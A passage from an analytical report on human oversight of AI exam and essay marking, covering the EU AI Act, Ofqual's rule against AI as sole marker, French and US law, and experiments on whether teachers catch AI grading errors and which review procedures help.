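Under Article 26, a school or university that uses the system has a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The exams officer would lack the necessary authority. It is less certain that handling 500 grades in an afternoon would also breach the duty, since Article 26 does not mention time, though "support" could reasonably include it.

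The duty concerning automation bias is fairly weak, though it is unusual for a law to name a psychological bias at all. It requires the company to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, and a company could plausibly argue that clear instructions and an on-screen warning do so. Overseers can be aware of the bias and still fail to resist it, and Green pointed out that even training only reduces it.

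The word "effectively" in Article 14 could in principle support a real test, but the Act does not define it by results. A company has to test and declare how accurate its system is, but no provision requires it to measure whether the system and its overseer together make fewer errors than the system alone. In the notation of the first section, the company must report something like *e*, but nobody has to estimate *c* or *w*. Technical standards written under the Act could add such a measurement. The Act does specifically require that two people normally verify a match from certain remote biometric identification systems separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent requirement for a failed exam.

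None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, which entered into force on 27 July. For education, they now start on 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The European Commission wanted to tie the start to how ready the supporting tools were, but legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations against reading the delay as a general pause in regulation, and the GDPR does apply in the meantime.

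A transitional rule in Article 111 may matter more than the delay. If a system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The 2026 regulation clarified that a system qualifies if at least one unit was in use or on sale by then. A private school could therefore buy a marking engine in 2028 and use it for years outside Article 14, provided that the company sold the same product in 2027 and has not significantly changed the design. The exemption is narrower for systems intended for public authorities, whose makers and users must comply by August 2030. That deadline should bring in many state schools and public universities. It is hard to say what counts as a significant change in a product built on a language model, since the underlying model may change several times a year.

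### England's rule against AI as the sole marker

England is outside the EU, and its general law on automated decisions has become more permissive. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with rules that allow most solely automated decisions, as long as people can find out about them, respond, contest them and obtain human intervention. A decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but the Act doesn't otherwise say how to measure it.

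Exam marking is subject to a much stricter rule. In September 2023, Ofqual told exam boards and other awarding organisations that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations, and it published its reasons in April 2024 (Ofqual, 2024). One is that the regulations define an assessor as "a person" who marks or reviews marking, as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains. Because this includes reviews, software cannot decide an appeal by itself either. The other reason is precaution, since bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marks unfair. In January 2026, Ofqual (2026) reminded schools that the rule covers every component of a qualification, including coursework.

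Ofqual's 2024 paper does not count computer-based marking as AI if human experts set the marking scheme and the software cannot adapt beyond it, so a machine can still mark a multiple-choice exam. Texas's arrangement would almost certainly break the English rule, because no person reads most of the written answers.

Ofqual takes a similar position on cheating. It considers using AI as the sole remote invigilator of an exam unlikely to comply. Its April 2026 advice note for awarding organisations, *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment*, treats detection software as a source of evidence that should not decide a case on its own, because the software can produce both false positives and false negatives, according to Digital Watch's *England's Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*.

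#### The reasons in the 2026 working paper

Ofqual's January 2026 working paper, by Williamson, gives fuller reasons than the 2024 policy. Besides the arguments about trust and explanation, it gives several practical ones. Ofqual requires a mark to take account of all the admissible evidence, and it is hard to show that an opaque model has done so. Without further tests, an exam board could not tell whether the model had based its mark on only the first half of an answer. The company that owns a language model can also update it without telling anyone.

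Williamson also argues that agreement with human marks is not enough. An engine can closely match examiners' marks while responding to different features of the writing, and students who discover those features can tailor their writing to them. High agreement on ordinary scripts would not reveal this.

English exam boards rarely reuse questions or try them out in advance, so a model that marked answers to last year's questions well may not do as well this year. Some researchers recommend having people mark a sample of answers to every new question to check the software, though they admit that this removes much of the saving. Williamson acknowledges that consistent results across many similar questions could reduce the need for these checks.

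The paper also raises a longer-term concern. Many examiners are practising teachers who mark in the summer and take what they learn back to their classrooms. If boards stopped hiring them, schools would lose that expertise. The boards would lose it too, and they would need it if the software failed during a marking season.

Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs that AI still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss 'signals anxiety' to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that he also expected appeals to become "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker.

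#### How well the paper's account of AI has aged

Ofqual (2026) described AI on its blog as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". The evidence for this was already old. Williamson notes that GPT-5 was OpenAI's latest model when she wrote, but the marking studies she cites mostly tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and engines built on BERT, a much smaller Google model from 2018. In one of them, BERT engines gave undeserved credit to essays whose words had been shuffled. In another, turning down a model's randomness setting sometimes made its marks more variable. Results were mixed even then, since one study found that GPT-4 marked short answers about as well as human experts.

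Models have improved much since then, so these studies are weak evidence of how accurately a current one would mark a history essay. Williamson's claim that language models lack real understanding has a similar weakness as a reason for the rule, because much of her support for it comes from tests of earlier models. The rest is a philosophical argument that no marking trial could settle. The other reasons are stronger. A more capable model can still change without notice, and its owner may still be unable to show which parts of an answer produced the mark. Better AI also doesn't change the definition of an assessor, although Ofqual could change it.

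The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time over tens of thousands of responses, and passed the responses it was less certain about to people. The association is a trade body that wants wider adoption. Its figure is impressive, but it measures agreement, which Williamson had explained is insufficient. It also doesn't show whether the people caught the errors in the responses they received.

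#### What changed in summer 2026

In July 2026 Ofqual issued a new version of its approach to regulating AI, which differs mainly in emphasis. When it introduced this version, Ofqual (2024) kept the same five objectives, from fairness to innovation, but wrote much more about efficiency, productivity and economic growth. The notice reproduced by BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* states that the regulatory approach "remains the same". RM, a company that sells exam technology, concludes in *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* that invigilation by AI alone still appears incompatible with the rules.

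A dispute in November 2026 showed how much a ban on AI as the "sole" marker leaves open. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the large exam boards, had issued guidance that lets teachers use chatbots such as ChatGPT to help mark coursework under human supervision. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London private school, called the guidance preposterous, objecting that teachers had no training for it and could use any chatbot, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*. The Council replied that AI must never be the "sole or primary" means of marking, and Ofqual repeated that AI cannot be the only marker.

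Neither reply settles the case of a teacher who reads the chatbot's mark first and then adjusts it by a point or two. The AI is not the sole marker, but it may well have influenced the mark more than she did. Williamson leaves open what type and degree of human involvement would be sufficient, calling this "a key regulatory question", but she says that monitoring should cover people and AI in combination. Ofqual's general conditions also require markers to apply the criteria accurately and consistently. That standard concerns the results of the marking as a whole and does not oblige a board to find out what the human check contributed.

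### France's rules for Parcoursup

France accepts much automation in university admissions but requires institutions to disclose some of it. In 2017 the French data protection authority ordered the government to stop deciding admissions by algorithm alone. Parcoursup, the national platform for undergraduate places, replaced the earlier system in 2018. A committee for each course ranks its applicants, and the platform sends offers in that order, adjusted by quotas such as those for students with grants. The government has published the code of the national algorithm. The committees may use their own software to help with the ranking, but institutions do not have to publish that software.

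A students' union challenged this secrecy, and France's Constitutional Council ruled on the challenge in April 2020. The Council allowed institutions to keep their software private because the law protects the committees' deliberations. But it noted that a decision on an application cannot rest solely on an algorithm, because the committee must assess the applicant's merits. It also required each institution to publish its criteria after the admissions round and to state how far it used an algorithm. Rejected applicants can separately ask for the criteria and academic reasons behind their own rejection.

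A committee could meet all of these requirements by choosing the weights for a spreadsheet, letting it rank 3,000 applicants and discussing a handful near the cut-off. It is debatable whether that amounts to assessing everyone's merits, and the Council set no minimum. Disclosure does at least give outsiders something to examine, and it lets applicants in France learn that a formula did much of the ranking. A candidate in England may never learn that a chatbot suggested her coursework mark.

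### Guidance and state law in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. The federal law on student records lets parents and adult students ask a school to correct an inaccurate record and have a hearing if it refuses, but they cannot use the law to dispute whether a grade was deserved. The Department of Education's 2023 call for "humans in the loop" was only a recommendation. In July 2025, under a new administration, the department sent schools a letter on spending federal money on AI. One of the letter's principles for responsible use was that it should be educator-led, but the letter did not define what an educator has to do.

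State guidance is often just as general. Washington State's education department advises schools to follow a "human, AI, human" sequence, in which a person starts the work with a question and finishes it by reviewing the output. A person can follow this sequence while only glancing at the output.

A few states have gone further and passed laws. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, covered decisions about educational opportunities and gave people the right to appeal harmful ones, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, legislators delayed the act's start date while they debated rewriting it.

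California's privacy regulator has written the most precise definition of a human reviewer. Its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover admissions, the award of credentials, suspensions and expulsions. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Like the European guidelines, the definition covers the reviewer's situation and conduct but not how many errors she finds. The exams officer with her 500 grades would clearly fail to meet it. But the rules apply to businesses, so public universities in California don't have to follow them.

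## Experiments on whether teachers catch AI errors

California's definition leaves out whether a reviewer finds the errors, but experiments can test this. Few researchers have planted wrong marks for teachers to find, and the main experiments appeared only in 2026. In the largest, teachers removed on average about half or less of an obvious error, whether they thought a colleague or an algorithm had made it.

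### A wrong mark from a colleague or an algorithm

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece a piece of student work that had been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an algorithmic grading system had. Each teacher then entered their own mark.

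The error was hard to miss because a list beside the work labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The study measured the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair one, which was 3 points if the teacher kept the 5 and zero if the teacher fully corrected the error.

| Version | Mean gap, colleague's mark | Mean gap, AI's mark | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
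| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.20 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The paper's headline result is that the gap in the harsh version was 22% larger when the mark came from an AI. That figure is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by the raw gap under the colleague's label. The raw means differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. The adjustment uses a regression that controls for the teacher's county, subject, age, education and experience, and for how generously they had marked a practice exercise. The adjustment is legitimate, but readers will probably take 22% for the difference between the two averages. The interval includes both 0.20 and 0.30, so the data are consistent with either.

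If no teacher went above 8, the average mark was about 6.6 when a colleague had supposedly marked first and 6.4 when an AI had. A student who had earned 8 therefore lost about 1.4 points under either label, and a further 0.2 or 0.3 under the AI label. The experiment cannot show what caused the much larger shared loss, because every teacher saw a suggested mark. Perhaps teachers anchored on the suggested 5, or perhaps many would not have given this work 8 anyway, because they didn't think all five answers were worth the same. Goulas and colleagues still found the difference between the labels when they moved the fair mark by a point in either direction, but that check doesn't explain the shared loss.

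An average gap also doesn't measure *c*, the share of errors that reviewers correct. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account of the study by one author's employer, reports that the AI label substantially reduced the likelihood of correction, but the published averages don't establish that. The raw difference of 0.20 could arise if one extra teacher in fifteen left the 5 untouched instead of correcting it fully, or if every teacher corrected slightly less. Every suggested mark was wrong, so the experiment can't measure *w*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil.

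The label made no detectable difference in the lenient version, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. A combined analysis gives better evidence of a real asymmetry, because it found that the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions. Under both labels, lenient errors also left a bigger gap than harsh ones, so teachers seem to have been more willing to raise a mark than to lower it.

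The experiment's public registration, Goulas and Megalokonomou's *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (2024), described a plan to compare the two labels with 600 teachers. It did not mention separating harsh errors from lenient ones. Averaged over both versions, the raw difference between the labels is only about 0.04 points, so the finding depends on that separation. Separating the errors is sensible, but the finding's dependence on it is a good reason to want a replication.

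The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was largest in these groups:

| Group | Adjusted effect of the AI label, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Humanities teachers | 0.53 |
| Teachers with high technological literacy, by their own rating | 0.49 |
| Teachers under 51 | 0.46 |
| Teachers with a master's degree or doctorate | 0.44 |

The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, teachers with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and teachers less comfortable with technology. It did not differ significantly between men (0.39) and women (0.26). An effect that is significant in one group and not in another does not show that the groups differ. These results therefore don't establish Monash Business School's claim that the teachers most comfortable with technology are the most likely to defer to a harsh AI, though it may be true. Goulas and colleagues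 acknowledge that some of the intervals overlap, and they advise caution. Still, the result gives schools no reason to assume that their most enthusiastic AI users will be their best reviewers.

### Why harsh AI marks survived

After entering their own mark, the teachers rated the first marker's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning, on scales from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues explain the result for harsh marks mainly by perceived ability. They argue that teachers see a strict AI as competent and so leave its mark alone.

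The ratings do not fit this account well. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. Their opinion of the AI was about the same whether it had been strict or lenient, but they rated the colleague higher when the colleague had been lenient. Strictness therefore doesn't seem to have improved their opinion of the AI, though it may have lowered their opinion of the colleague.

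The paper's mediation analysis, which tries to separate the part of the label's effect that works through a rating from the rest, has the same difficulty. That part is a product, *a* × *b*, where *a* is how much the AI label changes the rating and *b* is how much the gap widens as the rating rises. For ability in the harsh version, the product is +0.218, or about 73% of the adjusted effect. But if teachers rated the AI lower, *a* is negative, so *b* must also be negative for the product to be positive. Teachers who thought less of the marker would then have ended up further from the fair mark, which is the opposite of deferring to a competent machine. Goulas and colleagues instead describe the AI label as going with higher perceived ability, which conflicts with their own account of the ratings. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds could conceivably reverse the sign of *a*, but they do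 not argue that it did.

The analysis also attributes 47% of the effect to perceived responsibility. Together with the 73% attributed to perceived ability, this adds up to more than 100%, because teachers who rated the marker highly on one scale tended to do so on the others. Teachers also gave these ratings after deciding whether to change the mark, and someone who has just left a 5 in place has a reason to think well of whoever gave it. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive, but even that seems too strong. The estimated effect of the label does not depend on this analysis, because it comes from random assignment.

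Enthusiasm for AI does not explain why these teachers were slow to correct its marking. Their average willingness to let AI grade was slightly negative, at −1.03 on the same kind of scale.

### An AI detection report beside the essay

Software can also affect a mark without proposing one. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, by Du, Liu and Xian (2026), 214 university teachers graded the same Chinese course paper on online education. Each first saw a report from "AcademicCheck", a fictitious AI detector. For some teachers the report put the AI-written share of the text at 7%, and for others at 87%. Half of each group also saw four sentences highlighted in red, with a prompt suggesting that they be reviewed. The sentences were formulaic but had no obvious errors.

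The teachers gave these average scores out of 100:

| AI share in the report | No highlighting | Red highlighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 73.30 | 71.87 |
| 87% | 60.64 | 51.61 |

Teachers who saw 87% rather than 7% gave scores about 13 points lower when nothing was highlighted and about 20 points lower when the sentences were highlighted in red. Highlighting lowered scores by another 9 points when the percentage was 87%, but made no significant difference when it was 7%. With a pass mark of 60, the average teacher would have passed the paper comfortably in one group and failed it in another. On a coarser scale from 1 to 10, the average fell from 6.83 in the mildest condition to 4.26 in the most alarming one, but the evidence that the two cues reinforced each other was not significant.

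Since 7% and 87% cannot both be right, at least one group was working from a badly wrong report. It is less clear how much of the drop was the teachers' mistake. Someone who believes that AI wrote a paper can reasonably mark it down for originality, and some teachers may have meant the lower score as a penalty. Neither reason applies to the paper's logic, whose quality doesn't depend on who wrote it, yet ratings of logical structure fell from 4.49 to 2.89 out of 7. But the ratings of originality, language and logic moved together so closely that they probably reflect one overall impression, so the experiment can't cleanly separate a penalty for suspected cheating from a misreading of the text.

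The experiment also cannot show which percentage affected the marks. Every teacher saw a report, so the 87% may have lowered marks, the 7% may have raised them, or both. The highlighting came with its own wording, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the colour from that of the wording.

There are more reasons not to expect a 20-point drop in practice. The teachers read one paper, which the researchers wrote to be of medium quality, but nobody else confirmed that it was. Only 16 of the 214 teachers had ever used an AI detector or a similar tool, so most had no experience of false alarms. The two percentages were extreme, and Turnitin would not display a 7%. A teacher who knows the student also has other evidence about who wrote the work. Du and colleagues accept that the real effect may be smaller.

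Even a much smaller effect would matter, because a department could mostly avoid it with little effort. Du and colleagues suggest that teachers finish grading before they open the detection report, a form of independent-first review. Teachers' stated intention to follow up, such as by asking the student to explain how the paper was written, rose from 3.40 to 5.66 on a 7-point scale between the mildest and most alarming conditions. Asking the student is a fair response to a detection score of 87%, and much fairer than taking 20 points off without telling the student.

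### Overrides that make a right answer wrong

In both experiments, teachers gave too much weight to software. Teachers can also give it too little. Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* that when staff at a Brazilian medical school disagreed with an AI and kept their own answer, they were right only 29.4% of the time.

The task was to classify exam questions by Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental skills from remembering facts to creating something new. If questions are misclassified, an exam can look like a test of clinical reasoning when it mostly tests memory. The researchers built a classifier on ChatGPT, and it matched an expert's labels on 95 of 100 new questions. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the expert had placed 81 of the questions at the same level, "apply", and the classifier missed all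 four at the level "analyze".

In the second phase, professors classified questions with and without the tool's help. The detailed results cover two professors. One kept an original answer against the AI's advice 17 times and was right 5 times, or 29.4%. The abstract presents this figure as the accuracy of "faculty", but it is one person's record on 17 questions. The other professor kept an original answer against the AI's advice three times and was right once, so the two together were right in 6 of 20 cases.

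Taken at face value, these overrides spoiled more right answers than they fixed, so the professors' *w* was too high for an algorithm this good. But several problems make that conclusion shaky:

- The 20 cases are ones in which the professor had disagreed with the expert standard, and it's unclear how an answer that contradicts the standard could then count as right in six of them.
- If the description of those cases is accurate, the count leaves out any in which the professor agreed with the expert and rightly overruled the AI. Those would be the most useful overrides of all.
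- The professors worked on 50 of the 200 questions from which the researchers had built the tool, so the AI had a head start.

Lopes and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, but they did not measure confidence. The professors may instead have been poor at the task, since they agreed with the expert on only 45% and 63% of questions before seeing the AI's answer. The study illustrates how a harmful override happens, but it is far too small to estimate how common such overrides are. Its proposal that staff write down their reasons for overruling the tool is still reasonable.

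### Whether people plus AI beat the better of the two

Researchers in other fields have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. Many of these experiments also measured how well the AI did alone, which allows a stricter test, because a person who does better with AI than without it can still do worse than the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Adding a person helped when people were better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better. Combinations also tended to show losses on tasks that involved making decisions, as marking mostly does,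 and gains on tasks that involved creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 0.23 shortfall did not appear when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

Most of that evidence predates modern language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, combinations again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The method slightly exaggerates this shortfall, because picking whichever side scored higher in a sample slightly overstates how good that side is. Results also varied a lot between studies, and the researchers checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still,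 the pattern is hard to dismiss, because it appeared in two sets of studies with almost no overlap.

Medical studies show that the apparent benefit of working with AI depends heavily on the comparison. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 reports, counts 121 with positive findings, but the usual comparison was with people working without AI. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians with AI scored 33.6 on five clinical cases, compared with 29.0 for physicians alone and 33.8 for the AI alone. In the earlier face-matching studies that *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* discusses, people with AI help were never more accurate than the AI alone.

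The relevant comparison depends on who or what would otherwise mark the essays. Teachers who would mark them anyway usually do better with AI help than without it. But when an exam board already has an engine that marks better than its reviewers, adding a reviewer tends to make the marks worse.

There is good reason to doubt that these averages apply to experienced staff. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis. The typical participant did about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether the answers were right, and so had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the studies had conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, human–AI combinations did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* =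 0.12), compared with −0.17 without feedback. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without), which suggests that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right.

Berger and colleagues are cautious about this evidence. The intervals around both positive figures include zero, and no study randomly varied whether people got feedback. The idea that feedback helps is plausible, though it may not help teachers much. Unlike a forecaster, who finds out whether it rained, a teacher who changes an essay mark from 5 to 7 rarely finds out whether 7 was right. An exam board could create the feedback by mixing in scripts whose marks senior examiners have already settled, but most classroom teachers have no equivalent.

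### From one vignette to a pile of scripts

The Greek teachers marked one exercise in a survey that took about seven minutes, in exchange for a €0.50 donation to charity. No student received the mark. Real marking differs in ways that could push the results in either direction. Teachers marking many scripts to a deadline have less time for each, get tired, and work without a list of which answers are correct. But they may know the student, will have to defend the mark if someone complains, and can reread a script that bothers them. Goulas and colleagues note that time pressure and fatigue might increase reliance on the AI or provoke more independent judgement.

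The Greek experiment also differs from real marking in how often errors occur, because every mark in it was wrong. If a real engine is wrong on 5% of scripts, a reviewer should agree with it 19 times for each time she should object. A single vignette cannot be used to measure how that affects her attention.

But a teacher who reviews many scripts can notice a consistent error that a single script wouldn't reveal. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared current models' marks with those of teaching assistants on 56 student projects. On a 100-point scale, GPT-6 Sol marked 48 points lower on average, Opus 5.5 marked 41 lower and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 10 lower. Harsh AI errors are therefore realistic, and some are much larger than the 3 points in 10 that Goulas and colleagues planted. Yet Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation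 with the assistants' marks, at 0.74, so it ranked the projects fairly similarly while marking nearly all of them lower. Anyone who reviewed ten of its marks would surely notice, and could correct much of the error by recalibrating the marks together instead of fixing scripts one at a time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which found two models up to 219 points apart out of 1,000 on the same essays, recommends recalibrating with 30 to 100 essays that people have already marked.

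In *Human or AI?* (2025), a small exploratory study with teachers in Singapore, AI tended to give student posters too much credit for identifying problems. A school that warned its staff only about harsh AI marking could leave them unprepared for marks that are too generous.

Real student work may not have an agreed fair mark. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.05 between human markers' scores for physics essays. The Greek experiment could not be run on essays like those, because there would be no agreed mark, like its 8, to show whether teachers had corrected the AI's error. The experiments that measure error-catching most cleanly therefore use work where errors are easiest to define, and probably easiest to catch.

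A trial in an economics course at the University of Michigan gives some idea of what teaching assistants do with a whole term's marking. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 354 students to receive comments from teaching assistants working alone or with an AI called FeedbackWriter. For each item in the marking scheme, the AI judged whether the essay satisfied it and drafted a comment. The interface left the final comment and score boxes empty, so the teaching assistant had to act before anything reached the student.

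The 11 assistants approved 88.7% of the AI's judgements and reversed 11.3%. Lu and colleagues also had an expert judge 2,100 items from 60 essays, and the AI's judgements matched the expert's on 84.6% of them. If that rate holds for the whole course, about 15% of the AI's judgements were wrong, so the assistants caught at most about three quarters of the errors, even if every reversal fixed one. They probably caught fewer, since some reversals must have been mistakes.

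Reversals also fell from 4.7 per first draft on the first assignment to 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a clearer marking scheme, which seems plausible, but growing trust in the AI would produce the same fall. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how accurate the AI was on each assignment.

In interviews, the assistants said that they formed their own view before looking at the AI's, and that the AI tended to be too strict. They preferred strictness because they found a false complaint easier to check than a problem the AI had missed. The Greek results suggest that people may be worse at correcting AI strictness than they believe, although an assistant checking whether an essay mentions a particular concept has a more definite task than a teacher choosing a mark out of 10.

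Students who received the AI-assisted comments improved their drafts more, by about half a standard deviation, as scored by an AI on the same marking scheme. They did no better on a later test of the material. The assistants spent as long on each essay as they did without the AI, which may be why they checked its output reasonably well. A university that used the AI to save marking hours would be using it differently from the assistants Lu and colleagues studied.

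### Trials without published results

Three further registered trials by the same team as the Greek experiment address some of its gaps. All three are past their planned end dates, but their registry entries list no results.

*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a planned trial with about 1,500 teachers. A third of the marking tasks come with no AI suggestion, which would show how much of the shared gap in the first experiment was due to anchoring. Others come with a suggested mark, either alone or with a short reason. Some suggestions are right and some are wrong, so the trial could estimate both *c* and *w*.

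In *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali planned to give 3,000 teachers a real handwritten script to mark. A third would work without AI, a third could consult an ordinary chatbot, and a third would use an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. The student's name would also vary, to test whether AI reduces teachers' biases or adds to them. Teachers who consult a chatbot have to decide what to ask and when to stop, which is closer to how teachers use AI than reading a mark printed on the page.

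The third trial, *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (2026), by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, tests training as a remedy. Half of the 1,200 teachers start an eight-week course on AI immediately, and the other half wait. In the last three weeks of the course, 300 of the teachers taking it learn to check AI output for errors and bias, while the other 300 learn about digital tools that don't use AI. Both groups then mark work alongside AI suggestions of varying strictness, so the comparison should show whether lessons in oversight help more than familiarity with AI alone.

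## Trials of different ways to organise human review

Besides training reviewers, a school or exam board can change the review procedure by deciding when the reviewer sees the AI's answer, which scripts the reviewer reads and what happens when the reviewer and the AI disagree. Few experiments compare procedures, so much of the evidence comes from studies of a single design or from other professions. The procedures that best protect a reviewer's judgement also tend to save the least time.

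### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Independent-first review is meant to reduce anchoring and automation bias by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's output, so that they can compare the two. It takes a lot of work, because reviewers do the whole job before the AI helps. They may also become attached to their first answer and reject good advice.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested both possibilities with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. In each of 12 tasks, trainees read about a classroom situation and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons. Seven experts had agreed on the best pair, and an answer counted as right only if both parts matched. In one task, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The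 misleading advice was to call on pupils at random because the silence supposedly showed a lack of interest.

Yan randomly assigned 80 trainees to each of three groups. One group answered, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Another saw the recommendation before answering, and could then reread the task and revise. The remaining group had no AI. Six of the 12 recommendations were good and six contained a deliberate error, all in similarly professional prose. Yan excluded 22 trainees who rushed or failed an attention check. The AI groups' final answers were right this often:

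| AI's recommendation | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Good | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The 16-point gap under misleading advice is very unlikely to be due to chance. The odds of a right answer were 1.9 times as high for trainees who judged first (95% interval 1.4 to 2.6), and the result held when Yan included the excluded trainees. Those who judged first copied the misleading recommendation in full 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the others. Trainees who judged first still used the AI's advice, since 19.5% of their answers changed from wrong to right when the advice was good.

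Trainees who saw misleading advice before making their own judgement did worse than trainees with no AI (odds ratio 0.58). Those who judged first and then saw misleading advice did about as well as the no-AI group. Good advice helped both AI groups. Judging first seems to have removed most of the harm from bad advice while keeping much of the benefit of good advice. The comparison with the no-AI group is slightly imperfect, because that group received a prompt to reread the task and the judge-first group did not.

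Half of the advice in this experiment was wrong, which is far more than a school should tolerate from software it has bought. On the raw percentages, judging first gains 16.2 points on misleading recommendations and loses 1.0 on good ones, so it improves results overall when more than about 6% of recommendations are misleading. But the loss on good advice is uncertain, because the interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.60 to 1.13. That range includes a sizeable loss, which would make the threshold much higher.

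The results look worse when compared with an AI working alone. In the first section's notation, the trainees who judged first had a *c* of 53.5% (the share of the AI's errors they corrected) and a *w* of 34.8% (the share of its good answers they spoiled). At those rates, review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than 39% of the time. For trainees who saw the AI's answer first, the threshold is about 48%. Judging first made trainees better reviewers, but not good enough to improve on a decent AI. Experienced teachers might do better, and some of the "spoiled" answers may have been defensible choices that the experts did not favour.

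About two weeks later, 192 of the trainees answered six new tasks without AI. Those who had judged first got 47.2% right, compared with 40.8% for those who had seen the AI first and 45.2% for the no-AI group. The interval for the difference between the two AI groups runs from −1.7 to 14.4 points, so it is unclear from this test whether judging first improves later unaided judgement.

The experiment has other limits. Trainees chose from printed options, with no real pupils and no time pressure, and everyone received the tasks in the same order. The same experts approved both the answers and the AI's recommendations. Yan did not conceal the group assignments or register the analysis in advance. The trainees were also choosing how to teach, not marking work, and a marker who has just decided on 12 out of 20 may respond differently when an AI recommends 16.

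### Parallel marking in the Jisc pilots

Jisc, which supports technology in UK colleges and universities, began a year of pilots in 2025 to test whether AI could reduce the work of marking and feedback. Staff and students from 38 institutions took part, according to FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*. Jisc set few rules, but it required a person to oversee any use of AI to mark students' work.

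Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes "unintentional steering", in which the AI's comments looked so complete that they influenced the educators who were supposed to review them critically. Educators also risked only glancing at the work and the AI's comments before clicking "next". They were using AI to save time, and reviewing everything carefully would have defeated that purpose, so Jisc didn't attribute the problem to laziness.

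The most promising approach was a form of independent-first review that Jisc calls dual or parallel marking. The educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's draft feedback. The educator then gives the AI those notes, plus comments on the draft, and the AI revises it. To save time, the educator concentrates on the work's overall success and what stands out, while the AI goes through the marking criteria and writes the detailed feedback.

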